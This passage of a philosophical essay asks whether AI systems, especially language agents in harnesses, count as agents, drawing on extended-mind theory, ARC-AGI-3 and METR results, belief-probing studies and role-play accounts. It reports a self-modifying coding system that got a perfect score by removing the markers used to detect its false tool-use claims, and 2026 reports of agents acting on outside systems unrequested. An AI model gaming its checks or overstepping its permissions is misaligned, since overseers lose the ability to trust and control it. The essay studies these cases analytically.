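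They support this with the example of Sir John Franklin's expedition, which left Britain in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped its ships at King William Island. When food ran short, the men tried to walk out, but they all died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Boyd writes in *Culture* that there were 129 men and that the Inuit had lived off the same region for at least 700 years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen reached the island in 1903 and spent two winters there. He asked the local Netsilik people to teach him to hunt seals, make skin clothing and drive dog sleds, and his crew survived.

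The comparison isn't controlled. Amundsen had only six men to feed, and lead from tinned food may have poisoned Franklin's men. The experience of the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland is better evidence, because they already knew the Arctic well. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fishing spears. The survivors remembered these things but couldn't make them. They managed without them for about 40 years, while their numbers fell, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them how to make them.

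This is good evidence that people depend on others' knowledge to succeed, but not that they depend on it to *act*. Franklin's men were still agents after they left the ships, since abandoning them and heading south were actions. A language agent, by contrast, does nothing at all without its harness, so this evidence alone can't refute the narrower principle.

### Notebooks, charts and civilisation

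Clark and Chalmers think some of our surroundings are part of our minds. They start with the video game Tetris, in which the player fits falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees in one's head takes about a second, while turning it on the screen by pressing a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Players often turn a shape on the screen just to find out whether it fits. If the same turning happened in the player's head, we would call it thinking, so Clark and Chalmers see no reason to call it anything else when it happens on the screen.

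Clark and Chalmers's other example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. He wants to see an exhibition, looks up the museum's address and walks to 53rd Street. They argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up, just as someone with a good memory believes it before she recalls it. If he had written 51st Street in the notebook, he would have walked there instead.

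Many philosophers think it goes too far to say that the notebook is part of Otto's mind. One objection, similar to Searle's complaint about computers, is that marks in a notebook mean something only because people read them. Whether or not these philosophers are right, Otto is clearly the one going to the museum, even though he would struggle to get there without the notebook and someone else made it.

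The example also suggests an answer to the narrower principle. When we say that a language agent does nothing without its harness, we are comparing a whole person with part of a system. A brain without a body wouldn't do much either. If the agent is the model together with its harness, then losing the harness is more like losing one's hands and most of one's memory than like losing a library. People also built the harness, so on this view they built part of the agent as well as its environment. But we have already seen that people can supply an agent's design, and even its goals, without replacing it as the agent.

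In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins describes how a navy crew shares its thinking in this way to keep track of the ship's position near land. Two sailors sight landmarks and read off their directions, another writes them down, and a fourth draws a line from each landmark on a chart. The ship is where the lines cross. Nobody does the whole calculation, and the people who made the chart did much of the work long before the voyage.

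As the ship was coming into harbour on one voyage, its main compass failed, and the crew had to correct the readings from a less convenient one by hand. They made mistakes at first, but over dozens of calculations they settled on an efficient way to divide the work, which none of them had planned. Others had made their tools, but the crew repaired the arrangement themselves when it broke down.

In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, drew the much broader conclusion that human intelligence is mostly "contained not in our brain but in our civilization", in things like books, mathematics and the internet. He mentioned children who grew up in the wild and never learned to speak, and argued that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He was arguing against the idea that a clever enough AI system could rapidly make itself far more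 intelligent. He thought that civilisation as a whole improves intelligence, and that one AI system alone could improve it no more than one person can.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He pointed out that the part of the brain that handles vision doesn't develop properly without light. Evolution could rely on light because it was always there, but light doesn't contain the instructions for seeing. The same may be true of children's need for company. He also argued that a general dependence on surroundings sets no useful limit on intelligence, since chimpanzees depend on theirs too, and humans still became much more intelligent than chimpanzees.

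Yudkowsky seems right that the wild children tell us little about how much intelligence is "stored" in civilisation, and many such children had also suffered severe neglect. But he says he knows of no major writer on his side who thinks problem-solving can go on independently of an environment. He and Chollet disagreed about how fast AI could improve, not about whether intelligence needs an environment. Chollet used this dependence to argue against expecting too much of AI, while the reply we have been considering uses it in AI's defence. The two uses are compatible, because a system could be an agent without being able to make itself much more intelligent.

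### When the surroundings do most of the work

Human beings start to act before anyone has taught them anything, which seems to be an important difference from AI systems. In 1980 the psychologists Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer gave babies less than three days old a dummy connected to a tape player. By changing the length of the pauses between bursts of sucking, a baby could hear a recording of its mother instead of another woman. Most of the babies changed their sucking in the way that played their mother's voice.

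A baby doesn't get its agency from civilisation, however much it later learns there. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, argue that dependence on culture led to our long childhood. But there has to be a child who can do the learning. A language model learns from human writing before it does anything, so whatever agency it has may come entirely from things people made. This is a real difference, but only in where agency comes from. Babies aren't independent of others either, since they would die without constant care, but they still act.

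People also build and repair their surroundings together, as the sailors did, while AI systems mostly find theirs ready-made. But this is true of people as a group, not of every person. A prince whose servants do everything for him has probably never repaired anything, yet nobody thinks he is unable to act.

A more serious worry is that we can shape an environment so much that the system in it has almost nothing left to do. Floridi calls this "enveloping". A dishwasher, for example, holds the plates in position and sprays them with hot water, so it doesn't have to pick up each plate as a robot at a sink would. Some warehouses have codes on the floor that shelf-carrying robots use to track their location. Floridi thinks much of AI's success has come from making the world suit the machines.

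The dishwasher shows the problem with relying too much on the surroundings. If someone puts a paperback in it, it will wash the book like a plate. Engineers have enveloped people too. A worker on an assembly line may tighten the same bolt all day because someone has arranged for everything else to arrive in the right place, but she will still turn over a part that arrives upside down.

The dishwasher and the worker both depend on surroundings that others built, so this dependence can't be what distinguishes them. The relevant difference is how much the surroundings leave for the system to determine. As with preprogrammed procedures, we can test this by making changes that nobody planned for.

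### One model, two harnesses

A test called ARC-AGI-3 gives some idea of how much a harness contributes. It consists of small puzzle games on a coloured grid. The player isn't told the rules or even the aim, and has to work both out by making moves and seeing what happens. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the test and keeps some games back so that AI companies can't train their systems on them.

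When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5 per cent. By July it had scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at about 30 per cent. In September it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7 per cent in the foundation's standard harness, which doesn't favour any company's models, and 99.9 per cent in a harness with context-management features that OpenAI designed.

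A model can use only what is in its input, and a long game produces many moves and results. Context management determines which of these stay in the input, and in what form. Similarly, a person solving a long puzzle might keep the useful pages of notes on her desk and put the others away.

The model was the same, so the 37-point difference came from the harness. It is therefore misleading to say that GPT-6 Astra can or can't solve these games without naming the harness. But the model matters a great deal too. It had to work out the rules, which nobody had explained and which good notes couldn't supply. The foundation uses the lower score for like-for-like comparisons, and on that score GPT-6 Astra did about twice as well as Claude Opus 5, a difference that a neutral harness can't explain.

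An even better test would be to put a much weaker model in OpenAI's harness. If the weaker model also scored close to 100 per cent, the harness would look more like Floridi's dishwasher. If it scored close to zero, the harness would look more like Otto's notebook, which helps him get to the museum but would be no use to someone who couldn't read.

These results show that a model in a suitable harness can work out unfamiliar rules, which AlphaZero never had to do. But the games, like chess, have a fixed set of moves and a definite way to win.

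### The octopus's arm

Giacomo Figà-Talamanca argues in *From AI to Octopi and Back* that AI systems depend on people in a deeper way, because what an AI system does counts as an action only as part of what somebody else is doing. Figà-Talamanca compares an AI system to the arm of an octopus.

About three-fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its arms. When an arm fetches food, its own neurons determine where it bends, and a severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. The arm responds to what it touches, moves without waiting for a signal from the brain, and stores patterns of movement the octopus has learned. Figà-Talamanca concludes that it meets Floridi and Sanders's three criteria for agency (interactivity, autonomy and adaptability). But we don't think the arm is an agent, or that an octopus is nine agents.

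His explanation is that the arm lacks "functional unity", which requires a system to both produce and pursue its own goals. When an arm carries food to the mouth, we call this fetching because we can see the rest of the animal. If a severed arm made the same movement, we might call it twitching. Similarly, a self-driving car may choose a new route, but he thinks it is *driving* only because somebody wants to go somewhere.

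The argument works well against Floridi and Sanders, whose test doesn't require a goal. It is weaker as an argument about AI in general, because people also act on goals that others set. A taxi driver turns left towards the airport only because her passenger has a plane to catch, but the turn is still her action. Figà-Talamanca considers a similar case, a ship's crew whose separate tasks make full sense only as part of the voyage. He replies that we can see what each sailor is trying to do even if we watch that sailor alone, whereas a compass makes no sense without the person using it.

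That is true of a compass, but a language agent may be more like the sailor. Suppose it edits a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries a different edit. We could see which fault it was trying to fix without knowing who had asked it to. A severed octopus arm would presumably keep bending towards a missing mouth, however often it dropped the food. Figà-Talamanca could say that the language agent still didn't produce its own goal, but then the argument depends on where goals come from, which the octopus example doesn't address.

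He proposes thinking of AI systems as "responsive and contested scaffolds". A scaffold is a part of the environment that helps someone think or act. AI systems are responsive because they adjust to circumstances without further instructions, and contested because it is often unclear whose activity they serve. A system that recommends videos, for example, helps viewers find something to watch and also helps the company collect information about them.

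This reverses the usual picture by making the AI system part of the environment that others built for *us*. It usefully describes many AI products, but it doesn't rule out agency. A guide dog is part of the support that lets a blind woman cross a road, and the dog also acts. Figà-Talamanca himself allows that several AI systems working together might one day have functional unity, even if none had it alone.

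In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), the philosopher Maud van Lier makes a more limited claim about the chatbots of the time. Van Lier argues that a language model doesn't produce meaningful text by itself. The user has to write a suitable prompt, check the answer and ask for corrections, so if anything acts, it is a "collaborative agent" made up of the user and the model, with the user in charge. This fits someone drafting a letter with a chatbot, but it fits a language agent less well, because much of what the model reads is the result of its own earlier commands. People may still supervise a language agent's work, but we don't usually think an employee is only part of an agent because they have a supervisor.

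### Is agency something people grant?

Timaite and Castelle object to looking for agency inside a system. They think agency depends on how people treat each other, and especially on whom they hold to account. They borrow a scheme from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who describe agency along two dimensions, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that others may praise or blame the behaviour, and that one may have a right or duty to behave that way.

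Timaite and Castelle used this scheme to compare six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s, including Russell and Norvig's. All six involved control and design, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, involved anticipating others' reactions or having obligations to them. They conclude that AI researchers have mostly left out what makes agency social. Today's AI "agents" do little better by Timaite and Castelle's standard. The two ask whether we would blame such a system for a mistake and expect the blame to make a difference, or give it a gift and expect one in return.

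Agency doesn't seem to require accountability. The last survivor of Franklin's expedition, walking south with nobody left to praise or blame him, would surely still be acting. Timaite and Castelle could reply that he came from a society that would have held him to account. But a crow that bends a wire to reach food has never belonged to such a society, and it still acts.

Their account is more convincing as a description of moral and legal agency. A company can be liable for damage only if other people treat it as something that can be liable. They point out that California has both granted and withdrawn permission for driverless cars to operate. They also warn that companies may call their products agents to avoid blame when something goes wrong, which is a good reason to be careful about what we infer from the word. If a language agent deletes a customer's records, it may be true both that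 the agent did it and that the company should pay for the damage.

They are also right that individuals are not the only things that act. In Hutchins's example, the best answer to "Who is steering the ship?" may be "the crew". But the crew can find the ship's position only because each sailor does something, so a group and its members can both be agents.

### Do AI systems build their own surroundings?

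Some AI systems now make part of what they depend on. In 2023 Guanzhi Wang and colleagues described Voyager, a system that used the language model GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things. Whenever Voyager managed a new task, such as making a tool or fighting a zombie, it added the program it had written to a library. It could then use that program as a step in a harder task. Without the library, its progress levelled off. Voyager could also use the library in a new game world.

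This is a little like the worms and their soil, since what Voyager did earlier changed what it could do later. In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues went further with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding system that could rewrite its own harness while its language model stayed the same. The system proposed changes to its tools, tested each new version on a set of programming problems, and archived the versions that worked so that it could develop others from them. For example, it added better ways to view and edit files, and a record of what it had already tried. The share of problems it solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

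In a separate experiment, the researchers wanted the system to stop claiming that it had run tools when it hadn't. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect these false claims. So a system that can change its surroundings may also interfere with the parts people use to check on it.

AI also writes much of the software at the companies that develop it. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Some of this code presumably goes into the tools that Claude uses or the systems that train later versions of it. If so, Claude is helping to build its successors' environment.

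Anthropic reported this figure about its own product. The figure measures who wrote the code rather than who decided what the code should do. It would be the same whether Claude designed a large program or filled in hundreds of small pieces that engineers had already described.

People still set the conditions in all these cases. Wang and colleagues wrote the procedure that made Voyager store its programs, and Zhang and colleagues chose the problems that determined which versions of their system survived. At Anthropic, people decide what to build and what to train next, and they can reject a change or switch the system off. They also own the computers and pay for the electricity. An AI system may improve its tools a great deal without gaining any control over these decisions or resources.

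Nobody has this kind of power over humanity, but many people live under terms that someone else sets. An astronaut on a space station breathes air from machines that engineers built, follows a schedule set by people on the ground, and has to come home when her superiors say so. She has less independence than most people, but repairing a broken pump is still her own action.

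## How far do today's AI systems act as agents?

An astronaut who repairs a pump can plan the repair, carry it out herself and explain why she did it that way. A machine might manage some of these things and not others. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, therefore describes agency along five dimensions:

- *goal-directedness*: seeking out certain states of the world and holding on to them when something interferes
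- *autonomy*: starting to act without a prompt, and relying more on what one has learned than on what a designer built in
- *efficacy*: having an effect on the world without needing somebody else to produce it
- *planning*: doing something now because of what it makes possible later
- *intentionality*: acting for reasons

Each dimension has lower and higher levels. For the lowest level of goal-directedness, Dung uses Dennett's test, which requires that attributing goals to a system helps us predict, understand or control it. A pocket calculator fails this test because it doesn't keep seeking out any particular state. At the higher level, a system predicts and evaluates the outcomes of its possible actions, then chooses the action with the best one.

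A system's efficacy depends on how much a person has to do. A chatbot has no efficacy if it tells you which file to delete and you delete it, while a language agent that deletes the file as you watch and correct it has a little. Dung reserves the highest level for systems that act on the physical world without help or monitoring.

Acting for reasons is the most demanding dimension. Dung thinks a system does this if it can combine and revise its beliefs, and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. People meet these conditions, and some intelligent animals may too. He leaves open whether less demanding conditions would also be enough.

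Dung wrote mainly about chatbots, game-playing systems and robots, but his dimensions also apply to language agents. The ratings below are rough. The chess system is AlphaZero.

| | AlphaZero | Chatbot without tools | Language agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | High: it compares where moves lead and how good the resulting positions are | Some: we can predict it by assuming that it aims to give a helpful answer | Fairly high: if a command fails, it often tries another way to do the task |
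| Autonomy | Mixed: it learned its own strategy, but someone has to start each game | Low: it produces nothing until a user writes to it | Mixed: someone sets the task, but it may then run for hours |
| Efficacy | Low: it changes only a board inside a computer | None: a person has to act on what it writes | Low to moderate: it changes files and websites itself, often under supervision |
| Planning | High within a game, none outside it | Low: its plans usually end with the conversation | Fairly high: it can carry out tasks with many dependent steps |
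| Acting for reasons | Low: it cannot examine its reasons for a move | Disputed: it can state and revise reasons, but these may not explain its answer | Disputed: the same doubt applies, though its notes do affect what it does next |

Dung holds that one system has more agency than another, without qualification, only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. By these ratings, the language agent has more agency than the chatbot. We can't rank the language agent against AlphaZero this way, because AlphaZero is better at working out the consequences of its actions but can act only on a chessboard.

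Efficacy is the least convincing of the five. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have diminished agency. But the patient who wrote to her daughter with her eyes was in much the same condition, and it seems more accurate to say that she had fewer ways to act. Similarly, a language agent that loses its internet connection can do less, but it still pursues goals in the same way. Efficacy does matter a great deal for judging how much harm a system could do, which is one of the things Dung wants his account to help with.

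### Does grading avoid the question?

One could object that grading agency replaces a hard question with several easier ones. Harari and Margaryan disagree about whether AI systems are agents, and a score of "low to moderate" on efficacy for a language agent would satisfy neither of them.

Dung does have a yes-or-no answer to whether a system is an agent, however. He thinks a system is an agent if it has at least minimal goal-directedness, and that the other four dimensions count only if this condition is met. A robot that moved at random might start up by itself and knock over a vase without help, but it would not be an agent, because nothing it did would serve a purpose. For systems that are agents, the grades describe what kind of agent they are.

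Whether a system is an agent at all then depends entirely on Dennett's test, which all three systems in the table seem to pass. Anyone who finds it absurd to call a chatbot an agent will object to the test and won't be persuaded by the grades.

Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, gives a different reason for grading agency. Davidson's standard excludes every AI system, while broad definitions include nearly all of them, so neither helps us tell one AI system from another. Longin argues that AI systems in general meet the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, although Barandiaran and Almendros later denied that ChatGPT does. But Longin reads the conditions loosely, counting a program's goal as its own norm simply because people programmed it to minimise error or maximise reward, an inference the biological view rejects.

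Longin also relies on our sense that Sophia, a robot with a human face, has more agency than diagnostic software. This is weak evidence, because that sense may come mostly from the face. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook argues that the features we use to recognise agents, such as a body that moves by itself, are partly separate from those that make a system good at pursuing a goal.

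Crook's example is a system that recommends videos and learns from rewards for keeping people watching. It scores highly on goal-directedness and its parts work together closely, but it has almost no body and can't reflect on its goals. Viewers therefore don't notice that they are dealing with something that works towards a goal, and they may watch for hours when they meant to go to bed. Crook deliberately leaves open whether the recommender is an agent, and the explanation doesn't depend on the answer. This is probably the best argument for grading agency, since a profile can be useful even when we disagree about whether to call the system an agent.

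But the profile depends on which dimensions are used. Crook uses eight, including having a body, which Dung leaves out. A language agent will look less like an agent on Crook's list, and someone who thinks bodies are irrelevant to agency will say the list is wrong. So grading doesn't let us avoid the earlier arguments about what agency requires.

Chai and Railton, who updated their paper in July 2026, do not require an agent to have a body, but they include learning among their seven capacities for agency. Formosa and colleagues denied that language models can learn in real time, though Chai and Railton mention newer methods that let a system adapt while it works on a task. Chai and Railton also distinguish early versions of ChatGPT, which only reacted to prompts, from an agent you might ask to buy a cinema ticket. Without further instructions, the agent might look up films and reviews, consider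 what you liked before, and buy the ticket.

### Staying on task

Keeping going through a long task in which things go wrong is a better test of whether a system can pursue a goal than buying a ticket, which takes a few minutes. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures something close to this. It estimates how long skilled people would take to do a set of tasks, mostly involving software, and has AI systems attempt them. A model's 50 per cent *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it would take those people, that the model completes half the time.

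METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. If t is how long a task takes a person and h is the model's horizon, we can write the curve as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. If β were 1, a model with a horizon of 12 hours would need tasks of 3 hours or less to succeed at least 80 per cent of the time. The horizon doesn't tell us how long the model itself takes, since it may finish a 12-hour task much faster than a person would.

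In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March lowered recent models' figures by up to 20 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours. In May, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

METR also said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Most of those tasks are shorter than that, so if a model completes nearly all of them, its horizon might be 20 hours or 200, and a few unusual results could change the estimate a great deal. METR didn't consider its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust either.

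Success at METR's longer software tasks suggests that a system can keep working towards a goal despite setbacks, at least when somebody has defined the task clearly. These tasks usually involve running something, finding out why it failed and trying again, and a longer task offers more chances for an uncorrected mistake to ruin the result. The time a task would take a person isn't enough to show agency, since a weather forecasting program does calculations that would take a person centuries but doesn't persevere at anything.

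The companies' own figures show that people still do much of the correcting. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported the same month that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

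Also in September, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic did not rate it fully autonomous on any part of the research it measured. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so an outside check would be valuable.

An agent can have a supervisor, but it matters what kind of help the supervisor gives. If she only approves a purchase or says which of two designs she prefers, the system may be working out for itself how to reach the goal. If she has to supply a new method whenever the old one fails, she is the one adapting, like the designers who would have reversed the thermostat's rule. The overall rate of intervention implies that OpenAI's agents completed some of these tasks without any intervention, but we can't tell from it which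 kind of help people gave when they did intervene.

### Beliefs and desires in a memory file

We may observe a system's behavior for several hours and still be unsure whether it has anything like reasons. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that, according to most philosophical theories, language agents have beliefs and desires.

Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident was a language agent with a written description of its job, relationships and aims. The software kept a long record of what each resident observed. A language model picked out the important memories, drew general conclusions from them, and then wrote a plan for the day. One resident's description included the aim of holding a Valentine's Day party. This resident invited the others, asked what they would like to do at the party,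 and used their answers in its plans.

Many philosophers think that wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The resident seems to meet this condition. It also passes Dennett's test, because it would be hard to say what its many conversations had in common without mentioning the party. The resident may even fit Davidson's theory better than the dog that chased a cat up a tree, since the resident can at least talk about what it believes.

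Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that, on theories that define desire in terms of pleasure, a system without experiences has no desires. On Eric Schwitzgebel's theory, believing something includes being disposed to have certain experiences, so an unconscious system could be at most a borderline believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think we should reject such requirements. They argue that if intelligent aliens landed, we could find out that the aliens had beliefs without yet knowing whether they were conscious.

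On this view, the resident's beliefs and desires are sentences in its memory file. This is somewhat plausible because the sentences affect what the resident does. If someone replaced the party with a chess tournament in the file, the resident would presumably invite people to that instead. But a novelist can also use notes about a character who wants to hold a party to work out what the character does next, even though no real person wants the party. The language model might be continuing a story about a resident in much the same way.

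In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) object to describing AI systems as agents. They call much of "agentic AI" a sophisticated facade. In their view, a language model multiplies large arrays of numbers, and talk of its "beliefs" or "planning" adds nothing precise to the mathematics. They reserve full agency for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which at present only living things do.

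The word "belief" doesn't improve the mathematics of a model, but Dennett's Martians could say the same about the physics of our brains. The question is whether anything inside the model functions as a belief, and we can investigate that by examining the model's numbers.

### Paris or New York?

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) tests two models, Llama-3.3 70B and Gemma-3 27B. In one example, the researchers falsely claimed that the capital of France was New York, then asked, "What is the capital of France?" Each model reasoned in writing before giving a final answer.

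To find out which city was more prominent inside the model, they copied its internal activity at one point into a separate run, in place of the "x" in the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model went on to mention Paris, they gave that point a score ψ of 1 for Paris, and otherwise 0. They then averaged over the n positions in the written reasoning and the L layers of the network that they examined:

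BD(Paris) = (1/nL) Σ ψ

They called this average "belief dominance" and subtracted the score for New York from the score for Paris. A positive difference means that the true answer was more prominent. These are the median differences for 300 factual questions:

| What came with the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| The wrong answer, mentioned neutrally | 0.34 | 0.49 |
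| The wrong answer, from an unreliable source | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The wrong answer, from a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The wrong answer and an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

A claim from an encyclopedia had a larger effect on the models than a claim from an anonymous Reddit post. A neutral mention of "New York" had a much smaller effect, so the results weren't just due to the models reading those words. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern when they asked which person or thing a pronoun referred to.

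They then tested whether the internal activity affected the answer. While the model reasoned, they repeatedly added activity that represented the answer it had not chosen. The odds moved towards that answer in 67 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on the model and task, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They counted any movement towards that answer as a success, so these figures don't measure how often the model changed its answer.

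They also tested whether the models could detect these states in themselves. After seeing 30 labelled examples, a model had to classify one of its own scores as low, medium or high, without being told what the labels meant. Gemma was right 39 to 48 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Llama was right 46 to 54 per cent of the time on factual questions but did little better than guessing on pronouns. When the researchers changed Gemma's internal activity but kept the factual question the same, its classifications changed too.

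The study gives good evidence that something inside these models responds to a source's credibility and then influences the answer, but it is less clear that this is a belief. Being told to trust the user had a larger effect than the encyclopedia did. But a person could answer "New York" because of such an instruction without believing it, so the measure may partly reflect what the model is about to say. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define beliefs by their role in guiding behaviour, but a belief usually guides many actions. If I believe the bridge is closed, I will take another road, warn my neighbour and leave home earlier. The study looked at only one kind of action, giving a final answer.

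They also assumed that language models are agents. They were testing one item on a list of possible signs of consciousness, and they say that finding it doesn't prove a model is conscious. A similar study of language agents with tools would be more informative about agency, because researchers could check whether one internal state affected several different actions.

### Which thing would be the agent?

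Suppose a language agent deletes a customer's file while the same model is serving thousands of other customers from computers in several cities. If something acted, we should be able to say what it was. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six ways to think of an AI "self": as the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), one running instance, all the instances together, a line of successive models, a character, or the larger system around the model.

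The weights are a poor candidate for the agent, because a copy of them on a disk does nothing until a computer runs it. The chips aren't much better. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that one conversation may pass from a server in New York to others in Texas and California, and that a single chip may process several conversations at once.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Roughly, something has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, whether or not it really believes anything. He thinks the quasi-agent is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, which he calls a thread. If the company switches to a different model halfway through, the thread continues and we are still talking to the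 same quasi-agent.

Beckmann and Butlin are more inclined to say that the switch to a different model introduces a new mind. A model stores intermediate results as it processes each piece of text and uses them to process later ones. In Llama 3 70B, the 101st piece draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier results. A different model couldn't use these results and would have to start again from the written conversation.

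This is their reply to Jonathan Birch, who thinks there is too little psychological connection between one step and the next for anything to persist through a conversation, and who calls the lasting conversation partner an illusion. Birch could answer that the same model can discard its stored results and rebuild them from the text, so the stored results may not add much to the text and the weights.

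We can say what is acting without settling where the mind is. On a long task, a harness may start fresh instances of the model to read earlier notes, and pass part of the work to another model. The goal can stay the same throughout, so the best candidate for what pursues it is usually the whole system. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) also count the harness as part of the agent in *Agentic Large Language Models*, and the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest how much it can contribute.

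### Playing a character

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested in *Role play with large language models* (2023) thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A person who says she has thought of an object has usually picked one. If a chatbot says this and later reveals that its object was a mouse, we can regenerate that answer, and it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. So the chatbot was playing the part of someone who had picked an object, but it hadn't picked one itself.

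The model playing the resident of Smallville may have no more desire for a party than an actor playing Hamlet has for revenge. But an actor on stage only pretends to kill people, while a language agent playing a diligent assistant can delete real files. The agent has still deleted them, just as someone who breaks into your house and takes the silver while "playing" a burglar has still taken it. Shanahan and colleagues warned that a system with access to email or a bank account could do real harm by playing a harmful character.

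The role-play account is more useful for questioning how stable a system's goals are. In a test in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to play an engineer and then asked whether it was a large language model. It answered that it was both. When they changed its internal activity to move it away from its usual role as an assistant, it answered that it was not a language model. If a system's aims changed this easily, it would be hard to see it as pursuing anything for long.

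However, the usual character is more stable than the early role-play account suggests. Beckmann and Butlin explain that companies now train a model to play one helpful assistant by default. They also describe experiments in which models trained to write insecure code then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. This suggests that the training had changed something general about the character rather than a single habit.

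Beckmann and Butlin think the character might help determine which mind is present. On one of their proposals, a new mind could appear when the character changes mid-conversation. For agency, it seems simpler to treat the character like a person's temperament. Someone's patience may explain why she spent all night repairing a radio, but she is the one who repaired it. Similarly, the character may explain why a language agent kept looking for a fault, but the system as a whole did the looking.

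### Actions nobody requested

In 2026, AI laboratories reported that some of their agents had acted on outside systems without being asked to. Such reports can make it seem obvious that these systems are agents, since one might expect a system that only followed instructions to stay within the environment its makers gave it.

An unrequested action shows agency only if it is connected with a goal. A lorry that rolls down a hill after its brakes fail does something nobody requested, but it has no goal. A language agent might take an unrequested step because it would help with the assigned task, because it is repeating a pattern from its training that serves no purpose in the situation, or because it is continuing a familiar story about a machine that escapes. The system's own explanation may be unreliable, so it wouldn't settle which of these happened.

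Researchers could safely recreate the situation and change it, as with the mouse and the cheese. If the system stopped taking the step when it no longer helped with the task, and looked for another way when they blocked the step, that would be good evidence that the system was pursuing a goal.

This still wouldn't show that the system had chosen the goal. Chai and Railton point out that people want AI agents to form their own plans and sub-goals, since nobody can specify every step in advance, but that this freedom also risks producing sub-goals nobody wanted. An employee who forges a signature to meet a deadline has gone far beyond her instructions, but her manager still set the deadline. Unlike the employee, the system might not understand that forgery is wrong, so the action alone wouldn't make it a moral agent. It also wouldn't show that the system felt frustrated or wanted to be free.

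Disobedience is also a poor test of agency because it would exclude agents that do only what they are asked. A secretary who does only what her employer asks still writes letters, books trains and finds another hotel when the first is full. A language agent that never did anything unwelcome might do the same, and its obedience would not make it less of an agent.
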